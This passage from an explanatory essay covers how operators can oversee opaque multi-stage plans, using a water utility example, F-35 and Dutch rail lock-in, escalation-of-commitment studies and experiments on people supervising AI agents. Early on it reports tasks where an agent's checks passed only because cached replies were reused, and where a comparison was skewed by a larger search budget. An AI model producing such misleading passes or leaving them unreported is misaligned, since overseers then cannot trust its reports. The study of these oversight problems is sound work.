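Eight models then compared the programs with their requirements and scored between 0.13 and 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they understood what had changed. Another test used records of 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. Without seeing the objection, the models had to identify the disputed decision and cite the evidence for it. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. Sun and colleagues also compared sessions by length for three of the models, and the average fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest.

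Sorting the records by activity and linking each activity to its source raised most of these scores, but only modestly. With this method, the models found correct evidence in 37% to 61% of the sessions. Sun and colleagues ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so these figures probably understate what the best current systems can do.

They also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, checks of an online service had passed because the program reused stored replies and never contacted the service. In another, a new method had beaten an old one after receiving a larger search budget. Codex reported these problems only with the added review. The utility could be misled in the same way if the new scheduling system changed how it calculated electricity use per cubic metre. The managers would see the promised 8%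 saving, and the forecast would count as correct.

Even accurate records can mislead people about how much a plan matters. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied AI agents that follow written plans in tasks such as customer service. In each task the agent could usefully look up either of two records first. The researchers gave it a plan that put record A first, a plan that put record B first, or no plan. On the retail tasks, one model chose A as follows:

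| Instructions | Chose record A first |
|---|---|
| Plan that puts A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| Plan that puts B first | 0.3% |

The agent followed the plans closely, but the first plan asked for what it would usually have done anyway. The difference between the first two rows is therefore only 6 percentage points, which could wrongly suggest that plans have little effect on the agent. The no-plan baseline was also unstable. In a related experiment, reversing the order of a customer's records changed how often the same model chose A without a plan from 96.7% to zero.

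A model can also follow a plan closely without benefiting from it. When Li, Ning and Kong let three models complete 1,080 whole tasks, the plans' effect on success rates ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task type. In the retail and airline tasks, the plans strongly affected which record the models looked up first, but the results were not enough to tell whether the plans raised or lowered the success rate.

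The utility's managers could make both mistakes. They could treat a report that the crews completed every step as good evidence that the steps were worth taking, when it mostly shows that the crews followed the plan. They could also treat good results from the metering and the pump scheduling as strong evidence for the planner's judgement where it differs from the engineers', even though the engineers might have chosen those steps anyway.

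## When does an early stage commit the operators to later ones?

Even with accurate records and a clear alarm, operators can learn of a problem too late to act on it, because each stage changes the situation in which they make the next decision. A *commitment* is a change made during an earlier stage that raises the exit cost or removes alternatives to later stages. Some commitments are obvious, such as signing the water utility's ten-year contract, but others build up without anyone making a decision.

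### How commitment arises

The simplest case is an early stage that would cost too much to undo. One example is the engine of the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the US Department of Defense began developing in 2001 to replace several older types. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the history in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). In 2008 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, discovered that the cooling system would need more air pressure from the engine than planned. In 2013 it asked for a change to the engine's design. Officials had already finished designing and verifying the engine, so they decided it was too late and accepted that the engine would wear out sooner. They have since added $38 billion to the programme's estimated lifetime cost. They may have been right to refuse, because a redesign would also have taken money and time, but if Lockheed Martin had made the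 discovery a few years earlier, acting on it would probably have been much cheaper.

People can also lose their fallback because they dismantle it or because it decays. GAO reported in 2013 that the F-35 had fallen so far behind schedule that the US services were spending about $8 billion to extend the lives of older aircraft and buy more of them. The older aircraft were ageing, so that fallback would have got worse even if nobody had scrapped any. If the utility closes its treatment works, the staff will find other jobs and the pumps will seize up. The exit cost then rises every month, including between checkpoints.

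A half-finished project may be worse than either the old arrangement or the completed one, so operators may want to continue even if they regret having started. Lockheed Martin kept building F-35s while new computer hardware and software for them ran late. The military would not accept aircraft without it, so the company parked them. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), officials thought it too risky to have potentially more than 100 aircraft waiting at the company's sites. In July 2024 they began accepting aircraft that could not fight, and by May 2025 they had taken 174, which the services use for training. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4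 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials attributed part of the fall in fiscal 2025 to new jets that lacked working software, but they also cited corrosion and scarce parts.

Contracts and other people's expectations also accumulate. In 1986 ministers from France, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop a high-speed rail network. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) describes what followed for the Dutch section, the HSL-South. International talks settled on new track and a design speed of 300 km/h, which left less for the Dutch to decide at home. None of the arguments for the high design speed proved accurate. In 1994 the parties forming a new government wrote the preferred route into their coalition agreement, so anyone who wanted to reconsider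 the route also had to reopen the agreement.

When a plan is opaque, the planner may be the only one who knows how to proceed or withdraw. Two years after the utility moves to the new scheduling system, the control-room staff who ran the old one may have retired, and engineers will have reset valves and pressures to suit the new schedule. To go back, the managers would need a schedule for a network they no longer know well. They might have to ask the planner for it, and they may not know how difficult or expensive going back would be.

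Finally, people may be able to reverse either of two steps on its own, but not after taking both. Suppose the treatment works takes four months to reopen, and full reservoirs can cover the shortfall for that long. Suppose also that lowered reservoirs refill over a winter, but only if the works is running. The managers can reverse the closure or the new reservoir rule if they have made only that change. Once they have made both, the reservoirs are too low to cover the four months and can't refill while the works is shut.

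To catch this, the managers should ask whether they could undo the second step from the position they will be in after the first, not from today's position. If they can undo every step from the position in which they take it, they can undo the whole sequence by working backwards. But the costs add up, so ten steps that each cost 13 units to undo may cost 130 together, more than the 122 at which the imperfect alarm in the earlier example lost all its value.

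### Counting the futures that remain open

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, developed a way to compare first steps by how much choice they leave. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the *robustness* of a decision as the share of acceptable end states that are still compatible with it. If S is the set of all acceptable options at some future date, and Sᵢ is the part of S that remains possible after decision dᵢ, then

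robustness of dᵢ = n(Sᵢ) / n(S),

where n counts the options in a set. An early paper on the method, *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, applies it to choosing sites for new factories. The reasoning is that the best scheme on present knowledge may turn out to be a poor one, so the early, irreversible steps should keep as many good schemes open as possible.

Suppose the utility's engineers list eight arrangements that would supply the towns acceptably in ten years if rainfall stays normal, and five that would do so in a long drought. Analysts can use the index with several possible futures, as the Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* notes, and the results here differ:

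| After this stage | Options left in normal rainfall | Robustness | Options left in a long drought | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit meters | 8 of 8 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Sign ten-year contract | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Move pump scheduling | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Close treatment works | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The managers can make this table without understanding the planner's reasoning, because they count only arrangements that their own engineers can judge. They can see that closing the works removes more options than the first three stages combined, especially if the climate turns dry.

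The index depends on who wrote the list, gives a barely acceptable option the same weight as an excellent one, and leaves out what it would take to reach each option. The engineers also can't say whether the plan's own final arrangement belongs on the list. Managers who cared only about robustness would never close anything, so the index can't settle a decision by itself.

### Whether a step can be undone, and at what cost

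Researchers in automated planning use a stricter test, calling an action *reversible* if some sequence of further actions, a *reverse plan*, returns the system to its state before the action. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) points out that irreversible actions can lead to dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. The paper focuses on *uniform* reversibility, where a single reverse plan works in every state under consideration. This kind is the most useful for operators of an opaque plan, because they could follow the same written procedure even if they were unsure which of those states their system was in.

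One way to lose uniform reversibility is to overwrite something without recording it. If an action sets a variable to a new value regardless of its old one, different starting states can lead to the same result, and no fixed procedure can restore the right one every time. The utility would have this problem if the new scheduling system replaced pump settings that engineers had adjusted by hand over many years and no one had saved a copy.

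An action may also be reversible only at a high cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore adds a budget to the test. In its example, an AI agent shopping online searches for an item, adds it to the cart and places the order. Returning an item that has shipped costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Adding an item sometimes fails because the product has just become unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

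| Action to undo | Situation afterwards | Steps back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Item is in the cart | Remove it | 1 |
| Add to cart | Item has become unavailable | Search again | 1 |
| Place order | Order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add | At least 3 |
| Place order | Order has shipped | Return, search, add | At least 12 |

The agent can always undo "add to cart" at a cost of 1. Undoing a shipped order costs at least 12, and the last step may fail. Each failure adds 2 for the failed attempt and a new search, so the total may be 12, 14, 16 or more. The agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, but no budget is certain to be enough. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish a *weak* budget, which covers the lowest-cost successful way back from every possible outcome, from a *strong* budget, which covers the worst case. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 and no finite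 strong budget. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

They do not calculate average costs, because their models contain no probabilities. If each attempt to add the item succeeded half the time, undoing a shipped order would cost 14 on average. For many decisions, that average would be more useful than 12 or infinity.

Canonaco and colleagues also tried their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a weak budget for 900 of them, but a finite strong budget for only 383. For another 506, they found a way back that was certain to work eventually but had no upper limit on cost. These counts are weak evidence of how common such actions are in general, because 504 of the 506 came from one type of problem and the tests left 813 actions unclassified.

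The definition is stricter than operators need. The agent has to get the item back into the cart, whereas a shopper needs only to cancel the order for 1 or return it for 10. Likewise, the utility's managers need only an acceptable fallback, not their old network exactly as it was. But the difference between weak and strong budgets matters for any estimate of an exit cost. Suppose an engineer says that going back to the old pump schedule would bring the exit cost to 90. If the engineer is assuming that the old system restarts without trouble, and there is an even chance of a problem that brings the total to 150, the average is 120. The probability of a flaw needed to justify stopping then rises from 0.475 to 0.55.

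### When the alarm comes too late

Under the earlier stopping rule, these rising costs increase the probability of a flaw needed to justify stopping at each checkpoint. With a gain of 100 from a sound plan and a loss of 300 from a flawed one, the managers should stop when the probability of a flaw exceeds (100 + exit cost) / 400. The probability of a flaw starts at 0.2, and the imperfect alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 5, raises it to 0.556. Suppose the exit cost is 10 after the meters, 40 after the contract, 90 after the new scheduling system and 150 after the works closes.

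| Checkpoint | Exit cost | Stop if the probability of a flaw exceeds | Likelihood ratio an alarm needs | Should this alarm stop the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after the meters | 10 | 0.275 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2, after the contract | 40 | 0.35 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 3, after pump scheduling | 90 | 0.475 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 4, after closing the works | 150 | 0.625 | 6.7 | No |

If the first three reviews cannot detect the flaw, the alarm can come only at the fourth. After an alarm, the plan is more likely flawed than sound, but the managers should still complete it, because they would lose 122 units on average by completing it and 150 by stopping. A plan with only this late alarm is worth 20 units, the same as if they had committed to all five stages at the start. It would be worth 25.8 if the alarm came at the third review instead, and 40.2 if it came at the first.

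The managers are right to continue at each of the four reviews. At the first three, the probability of a flaw is still 0.2, below every threshold in the table. At the fourth it is 0.556, which is also below the threshold. The problem arises because the stages that raised the exit cost came before the evidence.

The fourth checkpoint would still be useful with better evidence. A test that always identified a flawed plan would raise the plan's value from 20 to 50, even with an exit cost of 150. A lower exit cost would also help. If the managers held it at 110 by keeping the old works usable, the threshold would be 0.525, and the original alarm would be strong enough to act on.

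### Building the F-35 before testing it

The Department of Defense chose to let development, testing and production of the F-35 overlap, an approach known as *concurrency*. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) compares how much the department had bought, or planned to buy, with how much flight testing it expected to have finished when it made each year's decision:

| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought so far | Total spending on them | Flight tests complete at start of year |
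|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | $0.8 billion | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | $14.3 billion | 1% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6 billion | 17% |
| 2014 (planned) | 179 | $40.1 billion | 52% |
| 2017 (planned) | 365 | $69.0 billion | 100% |

The programme was reviewed several times. In 2006 GAO recommended waiting to invest in production until flight tests had shown that the aircraft performed as expected. The department partly agreed but went ahead because it considered the level of risk appropriate. A year later it rejected GAO's advice to limit purchases to 24 aircraft a year for the time being. In March 2010 the cost per aircraft passed a limit in US law that works much like a stop condition: the department must then reassess the programme and certify to Congress that it should continue. The department certified the programme within three months. In November 2011 an internal review found too little confidence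 in the design to justify so many purchases, and said this supported "serious reconsideration of procurement and production planning".

These reviews led the department to cut the number of aircraft it planned to buy by 2017 from 1,591 to 365, which left fewer to modify when tests found faults. But the total it planned to buy over the whole program hardly changed. The last review, which should have come before mass production, was the one for full-rate production. The department gave that approval in March 2024, when the factory had already been working at or near that rate for several years. By May 2023, customers had already received more than 900 aircraft, over a third of all those planned.

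The cost of concurrency is harder to establish. GAO estimated in 2012 that the government would pay $373 million to correct faults in aircraft from the first four production contracts, and in 2013 it projected that rework would cost $1.7 billion over ten years of production. The $1.7 billion is less than half a percent of the programme's estimated acquisition cost of $396 billion, so rework alone doesn't show that the department was wrong to start early. But GAO also complained that concurrency delayed deliveries and training, and in 2025 it named concurrency and inadequate knowledge as the main causes of the programme's rising costs and delays. In the same report, GAO found that 475 types of departure from the contract's specifications were still unresolved in March 2025, some of them after 15 years. Programme officials attributed such departures largely to concurrency.

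By not testing first, the department gave up the chance to decide whether to cancel the F-35 with test results in hand and only a few aircraft to modify. Even with those results, it might have built the same aircraft later, with fewer faults.

### Two railways with two decisions to build

The Netherlands formally decided in 1996 to build the HSL-South railway and the Betuweroute, a freight line of about 160 kilometres from Rotterdam towards Germany. Cantarelli and colleagues argue that it had really decided in 1992, when the government began a special planning procedure for each line. An official inquiry later found that the cabinet had chosen this procedure for the Betuweroute partly because it would make the decision harder to reverse.

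The date makes a large difference to how badly each project seems to have gone:

| | Final cost | Overrun measured from 1996 | Overrun measured from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

These figures imply that the estimate for the Betuweroute rose from about €2.8 billion to €4.1 billion between the two dates, and the estimate for the HSL-South from about €1.4 billion to €3.4 billion. Both projects continued despite the increases. Anyone who compares results only with a plan's latest revision will miss changes like these, so the utility's managers should keep the original forecasts and compare results with those too.

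Some political parties had supported the Betuweroute on the condition that private investors would help pay for it. No such investors came forward, but by then, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, abandoning the line was no longer an option. The government's economic analysts also found that existing routes had more capacity than expected, so the country could have built the line in phases, but the decision-makers did not take this up.

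The evidence comes from only two projects in one country, with no comparison group of projects that avoided lock-in. Cantarelli and colleagues also define lock-in as harmful, so their cases can't show whether early commitment usually does harm. They call 1992 the point of no return, but they say elsewhere that withdrawal was still possible later, before construction began. The obstacles in 1992 were therefore mainly political, such as agreements with other countries and ministers' fear of losing credibility. Such obstacles can stop a government from withdrawing even when the country as a whole would lose little by it. Some choices also remained open. Engineers could still decide how to build the Betuweroute's tunnels, for example, and the HSL-South plan gained a stop at Antwerp.

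### Commitment without a big decision

Both railways had a date that researchers could look for, but the economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that people can become locked in without such a date. In his model, people choose between competing technologies one after another, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call *increasing returns*.

In a simple version, water companies arrive in random order and each chooses between two control systems, A and B. Half of them value A by 3 units more than B, and the other half value B by 3 units more than A. Each system also gains 1 unit of value for every company already using it, because there are more trained staff and better spare parts. Once A has at least four more users than B, even companies that prefer B choose A, so every later company does too. One system or the other is certain to reach that lead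 eventually, after 16 companies on average, and the order in which the early companies happen to arrive determines which.

Cantarelli and colleagues list four features of such a process: the outcome depends on chance events, nobody can predict it in advance, it becomes hard to change, and another outcome might have been better. The last can happen even when every company makes the best choice available to it at the time. Suppose B gains 2 units per user instead of 1, so that everyone would be better off in the long run if B won. A still wins if the first four companies all happen to prefer it, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

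Something similar can happen within a single plan. As the utility's staff learn the planner's methods and store their data in its formats, the next stage becomes easier to do the planner's way than any other way. If this experience raises the gain from completing a sound plan from 100 to 160 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for stopping at the second checkpoint rises from 0.35 to 0.43. The managers benefit from the experience if the plan is sound, but they now need stronger evidence to abandon it.

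### When commitment is worth the price

Some benefits, like those of the moon landing, are available only to people who commit themselves. A cross-border high-speed rail line is worth very little if only one country builds its part, so each country needs some assurance that its neighbour will build the other. Cantarelli and colleagues acknowledge that early commitment can force a decision, shorten procedures and let people develop land sooner. Suppliers and staff may also put less effort into a plan they expect the managers to drop, which makes it more likely to fail.

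The managers can compare such benefits with the value of the choice they give up. Suppose the supplier will lower its price if they sign for ten years instead of one, but the longer contract raises the exit cost at the next checkpoint from 10 to 40 units. With the imperfect alarm at that checkpoint, they stop 18% of the time, so the extra exit cost lowers the plan's average value by 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 units. They receive the discount only if they continue, which happens 82% of the time, so the longer contract is worth signing if the discount is more than 5.4 / 0.82, or about 6.6 units.

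A commitment that rules out stopping altogether needs a larger benefit to be worth making, and the benefit needed grows as the managers become less confident in the plan. If the probability of a flaw is 0.2, the average benefit must be at least 20.2 to make up for losing the checkpoint. If the probability is 0.3, it must be at least 35.8, because the plan is worth 15.8 with the checkpoint and −20 without it.

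Opaque plans make this comparison harder because only some of the benefits are easy to confirm. The managers can ask the supplier to quote for both one year and ten. But they may have no independent way to check the planner's claim that the savings will disappear unless they close the works before changing the reservoirs. They can still ask what they would lose by keeping the works available for one more year, and have their own engineers estimate the cost of doing so.

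## Do people stop a plan when they should?

In the calculations so far, the water utility's managers stop whenever stopping is the better choice. Real managers may have recommended the plan themselves, promised the savings to their board and spent two years defending it to the regulator. Those commitments would give them reasons to continue after an alarm, even though the reasons are unrelated to the towns' water.

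### Staw's experiment and its replications

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action *escalation of commitment*. The best-known evidence comes from *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer with $10 million to invest in one of two divisions. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen it. Everyone then saw five years of results. For some students, the chosen division had recovered and the other had kept losing money, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had read that somebody else chose it gave it roughly $9 million.

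Giving money to a struggling division can be reasonable, since it may be the one that needs money most. The informative comparison is between the two groups that saw a failing division, because they had the same figures and the same budget and differed only in who had made the first choice.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than he had tested. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, no matter who had chosen it. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and the replication left this step out, which may have affected the result. But Singer and Singer (1986) had already failed to find escalation in the same condition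 where Staw found it. Some of their participants cut the failing division's share and the rest split the money about evenly.

The newer results are mixed. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a similar study under the usual rules of experimental economics. They found that people respond differently to bad news when it means a financial loss on an investment they were responsible for. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports partial support for Staw.

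Personal responsibility is only one suspected cause of people continuing a failing plan. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of earlier studies to compare the causes and theories researchers had proposed over 35 years. Some theories are about what people need to believe about themselves, and others are about how they want to look to colleagues, investors or the public. For example, a manager who has privately accepted a mistake may still not want to announce it.

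Escalation therefore seems to occur in some settings and not in others, and nobody can yet reliably tell which setting a given manager is in. People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a sound plan at the first bad result. They may be especially prone to this with software. Several studies have found that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it does better than they do.

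### When it is reasonable to carry on

When a company keeps funding a troubled project, its managers aren't necessarily making a mistake. Under the stopping rule described earlier, they may be right to finish it because little remains to be paid.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add other reasons why past spending can properly affect a decision. It may provide information, as when a utility that has fitted half its meters has a much better idea of what the other half will cost. Reputation may also matter, because contractors will charge more to work for a utility that often abandons projects. Or the past spending may have used up the money or time that an alternative would need. A manager who cites any of these reasons might be right or might be looking for an excuse, and an outsider often can't tell which.

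Researchers have found several ways to separate good reasons for continuing from bad ones. Staw kept the facts the same and varied only who was responsible. Another method is to offer a choice in which staying cannot be sensible. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Nothing they had learned and no future saving could justify refusing, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this effect came from people's tendency to value things more once they own them, which leaves around 15% who seem to have stayed because of the work they had put in.

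A third approach separates how much people have spent from how close they are to finishing. Ting (2009) points out in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* that the two usually rise together. People who seem to continue because of what they have already spent may therefore be continuing because the goal is close, or because they want to find out more.

Białek and colleagues also describe research on doctors who continued a treatment that wasn't working, although they would not have started it for a new patient with identical symptoms. The utility's managers could similarly ask whether they would advise another utility to begin the next stage if it were in their present position but had never heard of the plan. This question leaves the remaining costs unchanged and removes only the managers' history with the plan. But people's answers to imagined cases may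 not match what they do. In one experiment that Białek and colleagues cite, the same participants gave too much weight to past spending in hypothetical scenarios and too little in an actual task.

### Investors who can stop after every round

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, should be unusually good at stopping investments that are going badly. They are professional investors who pay in rounds so that they can review a company's progress before each payment, and they lose their own and their clients' money if they judge it wrongly. About a third of their investments eventually fail.

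Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, combined interviews and other qualitative evidence with data on US venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, even though expected returns fell from round to round. Low remaining costs can't easily explain this, because a firm with less to gain from each new round should be more willing to stop. *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance in the venture capital industry* describes a related test that doesn't require judging any single company. If investors stop at the right time, their decisions over successive rounds should follow the same pattern as companies' chances of success.

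Some of the pressure to continue came from arrangements meant to prevent mistakes, as Devigne, Manigart and Wright explain in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*. An investment manager who has worked closely with a company may not want to accept bad news about it, so firms leave the decision whether to keep investing to a committee. But committees have their own politics. Firms also invest alongside others to get a second opinion, but the contract may penalise any investor who drops out, and the others expect everyone to keep supporting a company in difficulty. An investor who leaves may not hear about the next good deal.

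Devigne and colleagues followed domestic and foreign investments in 684 European technology companies. Domestic investors tended to keep funding failing companies, while foreign investors were efficient at stopping, even when they worked through a local office. Devigne and colleagues suggest this is because foreign investors have weaker ties to the founders and to local business circles, and because a local office has to answer to a committee with members abroad. However, earlier research had found that foreign investors prefer companies that are older or easier to assess, so better information may partly explain why they stop at better times.

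At the utility, this kind of reluctance would add to the rising exit costs described earlier. Suppose the imperfect alarm, again with a 0.2 probability of a flaw, comes at only one of the first three checkpoints, and the managers would act on it 90% of the time at the first, 60% at the second and 30% at the third. These percentages are invented, but they fall over time, as Guler's findings suggest they might.

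| Checkpoint with the alarm | Exit cost | Value of the checkpoint if the managers always act | Chance that they act | Value they actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after the meters | 10 | 20.2 | 90% | 18.2 |
| 2, after the contract | 40 | 14.8 | 60% | 8.9 |
| 3, after pump scheduling | 90 | 5.8 | 30% | 1.7 |

By the third checkpoint, the right to stop is worth less than a tenth of what it was at the first. The managers would still hold the review, and an auditor would find that it took place on time with the correct papers.

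### Milgram's thirty switches

The work on escalation is mostly about people who receive bad news and carry on. People can also fail to stop a plan when each step differs so little from the last that reviewers get no bad news at any single review.

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory, and asked them to give another man an electric shock whenever he answered a question wrongly. The machine had thirty switches, from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15, and the volunteers had to move up one switch after each mistake. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. In one version he mentioned a heart condition at the start and shouted to be let out at 150 volts. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In that version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts.

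In 1981 Steven Gilbert argued that the gradual increase in shocks played a large part in this result, along with the authority that many readers emphasize. The volunteers at first agreed to give a stranger only 15 volts, not 450, and no later switch was different enough from the one before to mark a natural place to refuse. Someone who had just given 195 volts and refused to give 210 would have to explain, at least to himself, why 195 was acceptable.

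Milgram recognised that the sequence helped to keep people from stopping, but he put more weight on obedience. He thought people came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling responsible for the results. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that the volunteers who continued did so more to help with scientific work they believed in than to obey orders. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that many volunteers had doubted that the shocks were real. If so, their willingness to continue is weaker evidence of what people will do when they believe they are hurting someone.

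Two of Milgram's results bear on Gilbert's argument. In another version of the experiment, volunteers could choose any switch after each mistake, and 38 of 40 never went above 150 volts. The machine had the same small steps, so small steps alone do not lead people to the highest voltage; something else has to push them to continue. In the version with the heart condition, 7 of the 14 people who refused did so by 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out. Of the 33 who went past that point, 26 continued to the end. People seem to find it easier to stop at a step that is clearly different from the one before. Milgram never ran the same procedure with a few large steps instead of thirty small ones, so nobody knows how much difference the small steps made.

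Most operators are under less pressure than Milgram's volunteers and have more time to think. Still, a planner that recommends a next step after every review puts some pressure on them to continue, and they may trust its expertise as the volunteers trusted the scientist's. If the reviews all look alike, operators have no obvious point at which to refuse.

### The self-torturer

In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which small steps lead to disaster without any pressure from others. Doctors fit a man with a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may try out the settings, and then he either stays where he is or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never go back down.

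Moving up looks like a good bargain every week, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always accepts, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting from 1 to 1,000 to the one before it, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance. Before he starts, the man should compare settings far enough apart for him to feel the difference, decide roughly how much pain he would accept for how much money, and set a limit. When he reaches it, he should refuse the next step, even though it will look as attractive as the earlier ones did. He expected this when he made the plan, so the attraction gives him no new reason to change it. If he learned something he had not foreseen, such as that the device was damaging his nerves, he would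 be right to reconsider.

The man prefers the next setting to the one he is on, and he can't undo the past, so why should a decision he made months ago bind him now? Some philosophers think it can't. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since whatever justified stopping at setting 250 would have justified stopping at 251 almost equally well. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman accepted this in 2012. In their view, the man has a vague goal, such as a life without serious pain. No single step defeats this goal, but a long enough series of steps will. He may take many steps, but he has to stop somewhere, and it can be rational to stop at a setting even though he would prefer the next one.

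Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a different solution in 1997, denying that each step is a good bargain. Two settings that feel the same side by side may still differ, for example in how likely the man is to call each one painful. If a thousand steps add up to agony, each step adds a thousandth of it on average, whether he notices or not.

An invented formula shows how this could work. Suppose that the pain at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 20*n*² dollars.

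| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | +$1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

He does best by stopping at setting 250. The next step brings $10,000 but costs him $10,020, leaving him $20 worse off. He could discover this only by comparing settings that are far apart, not neighbouring ones. The formula assumes that every step has a definite cost. Quinn's puzzle puts that assumption in doubt, but the practical advice is much the same either way.

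The utility could get into this position in the last stage of its plan. Suppose that at every monthly review the planner recommends letting the reservoirs fall one percentage point lower before the pumps refill them. Each change saves money, and no hydrologist could show that a reserve of 71% is less safe than one of 72%. The managers could accept thirty such changes without making a decision that looked wrong. But their hydrologists could probably tell them a good deal about the difference between 90%, 70% and 50%, and the managers could use these comparisons to set a minimum reserve before the first change. This minimum is a simple stop condition. By Quinn's reasoning, the managers would have good reason to reconsider it after a new rainfall record, but not just to save money by lowering the reserve another point.

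With an opaque plan, the managers also have to know what to limit. The self-torturer knows that the danger is pain, but the utility's managers might carefully set a minimum level for the reservoirs while the plan gradually uses up something else they never thought to measure, such as the spare capacity of the mains.

### People supervising an AI's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how people review an AI's plan and then its execution. The 248 participants used an AI agent for six everyday jobs in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each job and then carried it out one step at a time. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

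The researchers divided participants into four groups, independently varying whether they could edit the plan before it began and whether they supervised each action as the agent carried it out. Those who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who supervised approved each action, corrected it or replaced it with one of their own, while the rest let the agent run to the end. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result. Nearly everyone who could intervene did so at least once.

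Three of the jobs show how differently this worked out. The figures are the shares of participants who ended with a correct result.

| Job | What was wrong | No involvement | Edited the plan | Approved each step | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | The plan put two transactions in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Nothing | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
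| Average of all six jobs | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people in planning helped a little when the plan had a flaw they could see, but did harm when the plan was sound. All three sound plans got worse on average after people edited them. Approving each step helped with the trip, because the error was in a single action that a careful reader could catch, but more than three-quarters of the people who checked every step still ended with a wrong result. The differences between the overall averages were too small to be statistically reliable.

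The currency job most resembles the situation of operators with an opaque plan. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it made one of the two transactions and skipped the other. People who approved each step of the original plan found nothing they could correct, and all of them failed. The missing transaction was a flaw in the plan, which no one could change once execution had begun. One participant wrote that most of the plans had looked fine, and that it would have been better to plan, test, observe and then plan again.

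He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed 75% to 97% of the time for the sound plans, depending on the job and the group, but only 3% to 27% of the time for the flawed ones. The overall average was 50%, which is what people would score if they trusted all six of the original plans without reading them. Letting people edit the plan or approve the steps did not improve this score. The researchers think people were misled because the flawed plans were well organised and covered most of what the job required.

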